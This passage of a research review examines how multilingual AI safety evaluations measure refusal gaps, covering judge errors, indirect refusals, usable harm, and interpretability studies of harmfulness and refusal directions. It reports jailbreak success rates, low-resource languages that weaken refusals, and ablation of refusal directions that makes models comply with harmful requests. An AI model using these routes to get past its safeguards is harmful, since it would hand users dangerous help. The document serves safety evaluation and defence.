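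Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by counting irrelevant and incoherent responses separately. CroissantLLM, a small French model, properly refused only 29.1% of the disguised requests. Another 62.9% of its responses were irrelevant or incoherent, and the remaining 8.0% gave harmful help, a rate that makes it look safer than most of the large models. Sarvam-105B, a much larger Indian model, gave harmful help more often (34.7%) but also properly refused more often (63.7%).

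Older English-language benchmarks can also exaggerate the gap if models have seen their requests in training, as may have happened in Dahir's Somali test. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that translated benchmarks can leak into training data too, which could make models look safer in those languages than they are.

Reporting only the score for the worst language can also exaggerate differences. If a model's true score is 98% in each of seven languages and the test has 100 requests per language, at least one language will score 96% or lower about two times in three by chance. Retesting the weakest language with new requests would show whether the model really does worse in it.

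## Can refusals be scored reliably outside English?

LLM judges usually recognise a plain refusal outside English, but they are less reliable when the refusal is indirect or when a response opens with a warning and then helps. In a joint test by several governments, one judge missed more than half of a model's refusals in Japanese and about half of its unacceptable responses. Missed refusals make a refusal gap look larger than it is, and missed harmful responses make a compliance gap look smaller.

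### The joint government test

Singapore led the test, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The results appeared in June 2025 and again in January 2026 as *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), but the tests date from before February 2025, so the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, are fairly old. Both are open, and the results don't show which model is which.

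The full set had 699 requests per language, though some of the ten languages had only part of it. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Of the 699 requests, 251 were jailbreaking requests, which try to trick a model into breaking its instructions, and 148 concerned privacy. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and then human annotators did the same.

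Human labelers rated an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points.

Much of that gap may come from jailbreaking. The jailbreaking requests succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. If every request counted equally, this difference alone would put Japanese 13 points behind English overall. Many of these requests test whether a model will reveal a password it was told to protect, which is quite different from testing whether it will refuse to help with a crime.

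On privacy, English did worse than other languages. The share of acceptable responses was about 8 percentage points lower in English than in the best other language for one model and about 14 points lower for the other, or about 12 and 21 responses out of 148. Comparing English with the best of several languages makes it look worse. Still, English responses on privacy often gave a warning and then helped. Some Telugu responses were harmless only because they had nothing to do with the request, so the models' better English may have lowered their English scores.

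The judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of responses in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Resource level doesn't explain this order, since high-resource Japanese tops the list and low-resource Kiswahili isn't on it. The judge most often erred by accepting a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

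The Japanese team published the fullest comparison, covering 400 requests on privacy, intellectual property and crime.

| Label | Model 1, human | Model 1, judge | Model 2, human | Model 2, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 152 | 67 | 224 | 150 |
| Acceptable, not a refusal | 167 | 292 | 146 | 239 |
| Unacceptable | 81 | 41 | 30 | 11 |

Annotators agreed with every refusal and unacceptable label the judge assigned, but the judge missed 85 of Model 1's 152 refusals and 40 of its 81 unacceptable responses. Model 1 refused 17% of the requests by the judge's count and 38% by the annotators' count. If the judge missed no refusals in English, it would overstate the gap between English and Japanese refusal rates by 21 percentage points.

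High overall agreement can hide errors like these. The judge agreed with the annotators 95% of the time on whether Model 2's responses were acceptable. But a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them 92.5% of the time, because the annotators found only 7.5% of the responses unacceptable.

The annotators could see the judge's labels, which probably raised agreement. Also, 62% of the responses to these requests were in English, so the judge's errors may not all come from poor Japanese.

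In a follow-up test, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes hid the judges' labels from the annotators. The tested models acted as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. An agent's actions are harder to judge than a written answer, so hiding the labels may explain only part of the increase in disagreement. Both judges were mostly more lenient than the annotators, but they were stricter in Mandarin.

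### How judge errors change a gap

An invented example shows how a judge can shrink a gap. A model truly complies with 5% of harmful requests in English and 50% in a second language. The judge catches 95% of the compliant responses in English but only 70% in the second language. In both languages, it wrongly labels 2% of the other responses as compliance. If p is the true rate of compliance, S the share of compliant responses that the judge catches and F its rate of false alarms, then

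measured rate = pS + (1 − p)F

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| True compliance (p) | 5% | 50% |
| Compliant responses caught (S) | 95% | 70% |
| False alarms (F) | 2% | 2% |
| Measured compliance | 6.7% | 36% |

The true gap is 45 percentage points, but the measured gap is about 29. Most of the difference arises because the judge misses more compliant responses in the second language. If it caught 95% of them, as it does in the first language, the measured gap would be about 42 points.

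A researcher who knows S and F can recover the true rate:

p = (measured rate − F) / (S − F)

For the second language, this gives (0.36 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or 50%. But S has to be estimated from human labels, and a small sample leaves it uncertain. If people checked 100 compliant responses and the judge had caught 70, the true value of S could plausibly be between 61% and 79%, and the corrected rate between 44% and 58%. Checking the judge in English would take even more work, because at a 5% compliance rate a researcher would have to read about 2,000 responses to find 100 compliant ones.

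The reverse error, in which the judge counts gibberish as compliance, can make a small gap in compliance look large. Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English and complies with 5%, while in the second language it refuses 50%, complies with 10% and produces gibberish for the other 40%. The measured gap in compliance would be 45 points instead of 5.

The judges in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) were instructed to label incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical responses as safe. Under that rule, 90% of the second-language responses in the invented example would count as safe, compared with 95% in English. The study reports about 94% agreement between its judges and human annotators, but this shows only that they applied the definition in the same way, not that the definition separates a model that refuses from one that can't write the language.

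### Do judges give the same label in every language?

Researchers can test a judge's consistency by translating the same response into several languages and checking whether its label changes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) did this with six judges in English and five other languages. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

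For requests about violence and other obvious harms, the six judges agreed closely on which responses were refusals, with an alpha between 0.89 and 0.93 in every language. They agreed less on which responses were safe, with an alpha of 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, their "safe" labels matched 74% to 79% of the time, but alpha was slightly below zero in every language, including English. This disagreement came mostly from the judges' different ideas of what a safe answer was, not from translation.

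These results probably overstate how well judges recognise refusals in real use. One model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote all the responses in English, and Google Translate translated them into the other languages. The judges therefore saw translations of standard English refusals and none of the indirect or garbled refusals that models produce when they write directly in another language.

Comparisons with human labels give mixed results. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), the safety classifier Qwen Guard matched human labels on all 50 Korean responses, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones and 70% of the Swahili ones. The annotators read every response in Korean, so translation errors may explain some of the disagreement in the other languages. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement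 above 92% across ten languages for models that also interpret images, though an average can hide low agreement in a single language.

Human reviewers also disagree, which limits how well any judge can do. In the South Asian test by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.64 between GPT-4o and the human annotators and 0.67 among the annotators. In the joint government test, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again.

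Some AI models used as judges refuse to give a label. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests in ten African languages and tried three judges. For harmful requests, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to return a label in 5% of the English cases and 36% of those in African languages. Claude Fable 5 failed in 63% and 71%, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost always gave a label, so Azime and colleagues used it.

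Leaving out responses that the judge fails to label can distort the results. Suppose 30 of 100 responses are harmful, and the judge gives no label for 20 of these and 10 of the others. Only 10 of the 70 labelled responses are then harmful, so the measured rate is 14% instead of 30%. Because Gemini failed far more often in African languages, leaving out these cases could hide a gap between those languages and English.

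### Indirect refusals and translated responses

Annotators in the joint test found that the models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where refusing directly can seem impolite. Responses in Farsi often began with an explanation and declined only later, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start. In Cantonese, the models sometimes advised the user against the plan or described a lawful alternative without saying no.

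The judge's errors varied by language. In Kiswahili, it counted significantly more refusals than the annotators did. A single correction for all languages would therefore make some results worse.

Tools that detect refusals automatically have similar problems. Azime and colleagues ran two small refusal classifiers on the same responses. An existing multilingual tool, which was not built for African languages and reads only the first 512 tokens, found few refusals of harmful requests in most of the ten languages. A classifier that the researchers had trained on those languages found more, so part of the apparent refusal gap with English came from the older tool. The new classifier scored above 90 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, but the refusals in its training data were all written by one model, Grok 3, so it may do less well on refusals in other styles.

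Some indirect responses are hard to classify even for a native speaker. When a user asked in Farsi about creating malware, one model gave general information about software development and never mentioned the malware. This was a deflection, like many of the models' answers to political requests in Chinese. The joint test had no label for deflections, so such responses counted as acceptable but not as refusals.

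Wang and colleagues translated responses into English before judging them, which let the judge work in its strongest language. This seems fairly reliable for plain refusals, since the judges tested by Vishnubhotla and colleagues mostly gave the same refusal label before and after translation. Translation is more likely to change judgements of harm. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled an English response safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English version also lacked.

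Translation can also remove evidence. In Japanese, calling a request "a little difficult" is a common way to decline it, but a literal English translation may not sound like a refusal. A translation system may turn broken Somali into smoother English and make an unintelligible response look like a real answer. Once everything is in English, a judge also can't tell whether the model replied in the user's language. In the joint test, one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu requests in English. Judging both the original and the translation, and sending any disagreements to a native speaker, would catch some of these errors.

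### Are the harmful answers usable?

A response can count as compliance and still be of little use. In Dahir's Somali test, only Gemma's compliant responses contained any coherent Somali. The gap between Somali and English therefore shrinks from 93 percentage points to zero for Llama, and from 40 to about 9 for Gemma, when coherent help is counted instead of refusals.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) labelled responses by hand as harmful, harmless or unrelated. For plain requests in English and four African languages, the mix of labels clearly varied by language, but the difference in harmful responses alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). That is weak evidence against a gap, because the study used only 47 requests and all seven models gave the fewest harmful responses in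 English.

A finer method scores how useful each harmful answer would be. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring system, gives a refusal zero and scores other responses by how specific and convincing they are. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests in English, with an average usefulness of 0.8, and with 50% in a second language, with an average of 0.4. The mean scores across all requests are then 0.04 and 0.20, so the two languages differ by 45 percentage points in compliance but by 0.16 in mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

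Results with such scores support the same conclusion, though they don't show how much real gaps would shrink. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) translated harmful requests into nine languages, and the StrongREJECT scores were not high even before the researchers altered the models to make them safer. *Speak Easy* (2025) found that GPT-4o's answers to harmful requests were harder to act on in lower-resource languages, although they were about as informative. In the earlier *The Language Barrier* (2024), low-resource languages produced more harmful responses but also more irrelevant ones.

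The case that gaps are overstated is therefore strong for small models in languages they can barely write. It is weaker for models that write those languages well. Azime and colleagues scored safety and language quality separately, out of 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
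| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Llama's 44-point safety gap in African languages combines harmful answers with failures to write the language, because Azime and colleagues gave no credit for responses that were harmless only because they were incoherent. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that most of its responses were harmful. GPT-5.6 Luna's safety gap is only about 2 points, and incoherence can't be hiding much harm because the model writes these languages much better than Llama does. Gemma 4 may be the most worrying of the three, because its safety score falls by 19 points and it writes well enough for some of its harmful answers to be useful.

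### Single runs

Models can respond differently to the same request, so a single run adds noise to any comparison. Vij and colleagues used one run per language after a few repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results.

Suppose a test has 100 requests in each of two languages. In each language, the model always responds the same way to 80 requests and refuses each of the other 20 half the time. The true refusal rates are equal, but a single run in each language will show a gap of 5 points or more about 15% of the time. Averaging five runs in each language makes a false gap that large very unlikely.

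Running the judge again is less helpful, because it can make the same mistake every time. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked problems in AI-generated stories in several African languages. For Hausa, its agreement with its own earlier runs was 0.82 out of 1, but its exact agreement with human markings was 0.08. The task was much harder than spotting a refusal, and people also disagreed about it, but the example shows that a judge's consistency can be weak evidence that its labels are right.

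### What to record

Most of these problems are easier to see if researchers record five kinds of response to a harmful request instead of two.

| Label | What the response does |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines in a way that a native speaker would recognise, and gives no harmful help |
| Deflection | Avoids the request without declining it, and gives no harmful help |
| Partial compliance | Gives some of the harmful help requested, even if it also warns or declines |
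| Harmful compliance | Gives most or all of the harmful help requested |
| Unintelligible output | Is incoherent or unrelated to the request |

A judge that looks for harmful help before it looks for a refusal is less likely to be misled by an opening warning. Researchers should exclude unintelligible output from both the refusal rate and the compliance rate, but report how common it is, since they can learn little about a model's refusals if it produces gibberish for 80% of requests. They should also record the language of each response and any cases that the judge declined to label. Harmless requests need their own labels, so that over-refusal doesn't count as caution.

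Dahir recommends using several judge models, at least one of them from a different company's model family, and a second native speaker who can't see the first one's labels. A second judge helps check results that might depend on one judge's quirks, as it did for Mistral's Spanish result in the study that translated one part of each request. But judges can share a bias, as the two lenient ones in the government follow-up did, and a majority vote will then repeat it.

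Human checks also have to include responses that the judge accepted. In the Japanese test, the judge missed 40 unacceptable responses from Model 1, all of them among the 292 it had labelled as acceptable but not refusals. Annotators who checked only the 41 responses it had flagged would have found none of the judge's errors.

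## Does the model fail to recognise harm, or fail to act on it?

Small open models fail both to recognise harm and to act on it, and the mix varies with the model and the language. Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals gave no evidence that it could tell them apart. But when Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful Amharic requests as harmful. The activations seem to have contained information about harm that rarely affected what the model refused, but a harder test of the same model in Amharic found almost no such information.

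A model that recognises harm but doesn't act on it may only need a lower cut-off for refusing, while one that doesn't recognise harm probably needs retraining.

### How researchers find the direction

To find a harmfulness direction, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its activations at one layer. They average the activations for each set, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the result to length one. If μ_H and μ_N are the two averages, the direction is

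v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

where ‖ ‖ means length. The harmfulness score of a request x with activations h(x) is its projection on that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activations (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The harmful average scores 7.8 and the harmless average 2.8, so this request looks more like the harmful ones.

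A direction found this way may have nothing to do with refusal, because the two sets of requests might also differ in length or style. To test for a causal link, researchers change the direction's strength inside the model and see whether the model's responses change. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the refusal direction with this test in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each chat model they studied, removing a single direction made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

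A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests can therefore be both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues calculate what they call a refusal direction in almost the same way that Aziz and colleagues calculate what they call a harmfulness direction. One difference is that Wang and colleagues first discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. This filtering matters little in English, but in a language where the model seldom refuses, it may leave only a few unusual requests to average.

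### The case for weak recognition

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from English requests and tested it in 13 other languages. Removing it sharply reduced refusal in every language where the models normally refused. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked about as well. The models therefore seem to refuse in much the same way in every language, so if they refuse too rarely in one, there must be another cause.

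Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful and harmless requests less clearly outside English. In their plots of the models' activations, the harmful requests that they failed to refuse lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones.

They measured the separation with silhouette scores. For each request, let a be its average distance from the other requests in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group. The silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

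| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 (1.9%) | 0.39 (9.6%) | 0.31 (0.4%) |
| German | 0.22 (3.5%) | 0.24 (13.5%) | 0.29 (1.4%) |
| Chinese | 0.23 (11.9%) | 0.20 (14.9%) | 0.28 (3.1%) |
| Thai | 0.24 (10.0%) | 0.21 (21.0%) | 0.28 (4.5%) |
| Yoruba | 0.32 (82.9%) | 0.29 (74.0%) | 0.23 (56.6%) |

All three models separate harmful from harmless requests best in English, but Yoruba is a problem for the idea that poor separation explains why models fail to refuse. Llama separated the two kinds of request better in Yoruba than in German, yet it failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Qwen shows the same mismatch. Only Gemma has its worst separation in the language where it refuses least.

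Wang and colleagues reply that the Yoruba groups are compact but close together. A silhouette score compares the distance between groups with the spread within them, so two tight groups can score well even when they are close. But a classifier could then still separate harmful Yoruba requests from harmless ones. The problem would be that the harmful ones don't score high enough to trigger a refusal, which is close to the rival explanation.

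The measurements also come from the layer where the direction most affects refusal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model must recognise harm before this stage. If a model recognised harm clearly but failed to pass the information on, the two groups could overlap at this layer too.

### The case for failure to act

Aziz and colleagues combined requests in ten high-resource languages to compute one harmfulness direction for each of three models. When they removed it, Qwen2.5-7B refused almost no harmful requests in those languages, and Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B each refused less than 15%. This is evidence that the direction helps cause the models to refuse.

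They then used the same direction to score requests in medium- and low-resource languages. To measure how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones, they used AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the models refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

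Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so a cut-off chosen for high-resource languages missed many of them. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to choose a better cut-off. Computing a new direction from so few examples usually worked less well, which suggests the shared direction was still useful.

This shows that researchers can sort the requests, but not that the model can use the same information. Aziz and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the activations and used it to steer the model. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, they strengthened the harmfulness direction, and otherwise they removed it. With 32 labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests from the language being tested, average refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%. Refusal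 of harmless requests rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

The next table shows the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in those six languages, in percentage points. After the change, the model still did not refuse some harmful requests. The last column gives the share of these that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier without local examples | Classifier with local examples | Remaining failures labelled harmful |
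|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 50.3% |

Most of Gemma's remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier did not recognise. In most of Qwen's, the classifier recognised the harm, but the model still did not refuse, even with the direction strengthened. Llama's failures were split evenly between these two kinds, and without local examples the classifier made Llama worse than it was originally.

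A low harmfulness score can't fully explain Qwen's failures, since strengthening the direction should have made up for it. For 52.1% of all harmful requests in Amharic, the classifier caught the request but the model still did not refuse. Qwen may have been unable to write a recognisable refusal in Amharic. The judge had instructions to count garbled responses as non-refusals, so a garbled attempt at refusal would count as a failure.

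### What Llama's refusal rates imply

We can apply the signal detection formulas to the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues report for each language. Llama refused 92.7% of harmful requests in English and 38.6% in Swahili. It refused only two of 500 harmless requests in English (0.4%) and four of 500 in Swahili (0.8%). With counts this small, researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, as *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) does. This also keeps d′ finite when a rate is zero.

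| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Threshold above harmless mean | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 0.4% | 2.58 | 4.02 | 0.57 |
| Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 2.37 | 2.08 | 1.33 |

The distance between harmful and harmless requests, d′, is about half as large in Swahili, while the threshold has hardly moved relative to the harmless requests. The criterion c has more than doubled, but this is weak evidence that the threshold shifted, because d′ has fallen so far. Llama therefore seems to separate harmful from harmless requests less well in Swahili.

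These results don't fit an equal fall in every score. To lower refusal of harmful requests this much, all scores would have to fall by 1.73 standard deviations. Llama would then refuse fewer than one harmless request in 100,000, but it appeared to refuse four in 500.

Those four Swahili refusals are weak evidence, though. When people checked a sample of responses in low-resource languages, they found that the judge had labelled 32 of 473 non-refusals as refusals. It could have made the same mistake with all four, so a fall in every score remains possible.

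Poorer separation is also compatible with the high AUCs. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a rate. The Swahili d′ of 2.08 gives an AUC of 0.93, which is high but still far below the 0.998 that the English figures imply. The table shows how many harmful requests a model would refuse at different AUCs if its threshold stayed at the English value of 2.58.

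| AUC | d′ | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 4.07 | 93% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 63% |
| 0.93 | 2.09 | 31% |
| 0.85 | 1.47 | 13% |

A model that refuses only one harmless request in 200 has a very high threshold for refusing, so it will refuse most harmful requests only if they are very easy to tell apart from harmless ones. At that threshold, a model with an AUC of 0.85 could refuse just 13% of harmful requests even if its refusals use all the information it has about which requests are harmful. A high AUC with a low refusal rate is therefore not enough to show that a model recognises harm but fails to act on it.

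Qwen's results in Amharic are stronger evidence. Its refusals did not separate the two kinds of request at all (d′ = −0.10), but its activations separated them much better than chance.

### Does the direction track harm or something else?

The harmful requests in these tests are for things like weapons or fraud, while most of the harmless ones are ordinary instructions. A direction in the model's activations could therefore separate the two groups by subject or style, even if it doesn't represent harm.

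Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this by changing the harmless requests. They trained classifiers on English activations and used them to sort translated requests in nine other languages. One test compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and the other used XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The table gives AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B in English and six of the nine languages.

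| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Look-alike harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The classifier worked almost perfectly in every language with ordinary harmless requests, but it was little better than guessing with look-alikes in Amharic. Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B gave nearly the same results, with an AUC of 0.547 for Amharic look-alikes. Length alone was a useful clue with ordinary harmless requests, where a classifier given only each request's length had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for look-alikes.

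Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself weakens in low-resource languages. Translation quality is unlikely to be the whole cause. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores when the researchers translated the requests back into English, but AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Still, look-alike requests may differ from harmful ones by only a word or two, and a translation can lose that difference without scoring badly overall. Both models also ran in compressed four-bit form, as did most of Dahir's.

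One sentence in the paper describes the "harmful" XSTest requests as safe. This is probably a mistake, since Gupta and Tanwisuth, who used the same collection, say it contains both safe requests and unsafe ones written for contrast. If both groups were safe, the test would not measure anything about harm.

A third study, *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), used closely matched requests and reached a more favourable result. A language model rewrote 385 harmful requests, replacing only the harmful phrases, and people checked that each pair had the same structure and length. In three small open models, classifiers could usually tell the two versions apart in languages such as Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, with AUCs of at least 0.85. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the later layers.

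The Swahili results can be reconciled because Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate classifier in each language, whereas Balani and Panda used one trained in English. The model's activations may encode harm along a different direction in Swahili than in English. A classifier trained in Swahili would detect this, but a refusal mechanism learned from English examples might not respond to it. Alternatively, the Swahili classifier may have learned to detect particular harmful words, which would not require the model to have recognised the harm.

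### Four results for one language

Amharic in Qwen2.5 is the best case for comparing the studies, because three of them tested it. Oppong and colleagues' figure is the gap between harmful and harmless scores in Amharic, as a share of the same gap in English.

| Study | Harmless requests | Learned from | Result in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Ordinary instructions | Ten high-resource languages and 64 Amharic examples | 83.6% of harmful requests labelled harmful |
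| Balani and Panda | Ordinary instructions | English | AUC of 0.977 |
| Balani and Panda | Look-alikes | English | AUC of 0.561 |
| Oppong and colleagues | Safe requests in Amharic | English | Score gap −1.2% of the English gap |

The first three results could all be right if Qwen's activations in Amharic reflect a request's subject and style but contain little information about whether it is harmful. In that case the model has not really recognised the harm, and the 83.6% figure overstates its ability to do so. A model that refused requests based on their subject and style would also refuse many harmless ones about sensitive subjects.

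The fourth result is harder to fit with the second. If the English direction separated harmful from harmless Amharic requests almost perfectly, the harmful ones should have scored higher on average, but Oppong and colleagues found no gap. Their harmful requests were mostly questions from the Do-Not-Answer collection, while the other two studies used mostly direct instructions to do harm. They also measured every model at the same layer, which may not have been the best one for Qwen. Measuring both sets of requests at the same layer would show whether the requests or the choice of layer explains the conflict.

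### Languages in which the model almost never refuses

Yoruba was the only low-resource language in the study by Wang and colleagues. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova counts every response that isn't a refusal as compliance, so these figures may include many unusable responses.

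High rates like these make the causal test hard to interpret. If a model already fails to refuse 92% of harmful requests, removing a direction can raise that figure by no more than 8 points, however important the direction is. To correct for this ceiling, Ivanova divides the observed rise by the largest rise possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, removing the English direction raised the Tajik rate from 92.0% to 99.1%, which is only 7 points but 89% of the possible rise. The next table gives Δ for every combination of languages, calculated from the rates in the paper's appendix.

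| Direction from | Tested in English | Tested in Belarusian | Tested in Bashkir | Tested in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
| Bashkir | 1% | 26% | −130% | −91% |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

The few refusals that remain in Bashkir and Tajik depend on the English direction, which supports a shared refusal mechanism. But directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests mostly don't work, even in those languages. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

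Removing the Tajik direction raised the compliance rate in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, 63% of the possible rise, and had a smaller effect in English. The Tajik requests therefore contained part of the shared signal. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusal in any language, which is too strong for Tajik.

The correction also exaggerates small changes when there is little room for a rise. The model initially refused only about 46 of 572 harmful requests in Tajik, so each additional refusal lowers Δ by about 2 percentage points. The −91% in the table corresponds to 42 more refusals.

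Some evidence suggests that the model recognises harm only weakly in these languages. The silhouette score was 0.36 in English and 0.17 in Belarusian, but only 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one. However, the Bashkir direction was more similar to the English one at later layers, and the Tajik direction was more similar at earlier layers. Measuring every language at the English layer may therefore understate what the model recognises.

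Strengthening the English refusal direction lowered Qwen's compliance from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, so Qwen can refuse requests in these languages. This doesn't show that it had recognised the requests as harmful, because adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and Ivanova reports no test of harmless requests.

### Between recognition and refusal

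A test with harmless requests gives better evidence of a failure to act. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studies Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the main Indian languages. The model reasons in text before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only a few of its many specialised parts, called experts.

They computed a separate harmfulness direction in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They compared these directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the middle of the network, the cosine was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. Sarvam therefore represents harm in much the same way in all six languages.

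However, the signal was weaker outside English. Before scaling to length one, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages. At a cosine of 0.9 with the English direction, the gap between harmful and harmless scores along that direction would be 53% to 60% as large as in English. In the study by Oppong and colleagues, the equivalent figure for Swahili in Llama was 27%.

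Kompella and Mahajan then strengthened the harmfulness direction while Sarvam wrote its responses. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%), but only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same strength, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests.

This contrast is the best evidence in any of these studies that a model recognised harm without acting on it. The same push produced many refusals of harmful requests and few of harmless ones, so the harmful requests must already have been closer to the threshold for refusal. The two sets of requests may also have differed in subject, but this is less likely than in tests with ordinary instructions because each harmful request was paired with a closely matched harmless one.

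The researchers also compared activations when Sarvam refused with activations when it answered. The difference was largest in the last layers. At every layer, it was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction (cosine no larger than 0.10). The model therefore seems to recognise harm and produce refusals through different mechanisms.

Because the two directions are at a right angle, a later part of the model has to convert the harmfulness signal into a refusal signal. The two steps are still connected, since strengthening the harmfulness direction caused refusals. But the conversion could fail in one language even if the model recognised the harm.

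Sarvam's refusal gap between languages may arise because different experts within the model produce refusals in different languages. Training in English could then strengthen some experts and leave others unchanged. In the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language, but in the last layer the overlap was no more than two. The researchers did not test whether this lack of overlap causes the refusal gap.

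They found the same loss of overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, which failed to refuse 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. But they ran this model without a reasoning stage, so these results can't confirm their findings about how refusal develops as Sarvam writes.

### Why the studies disagree

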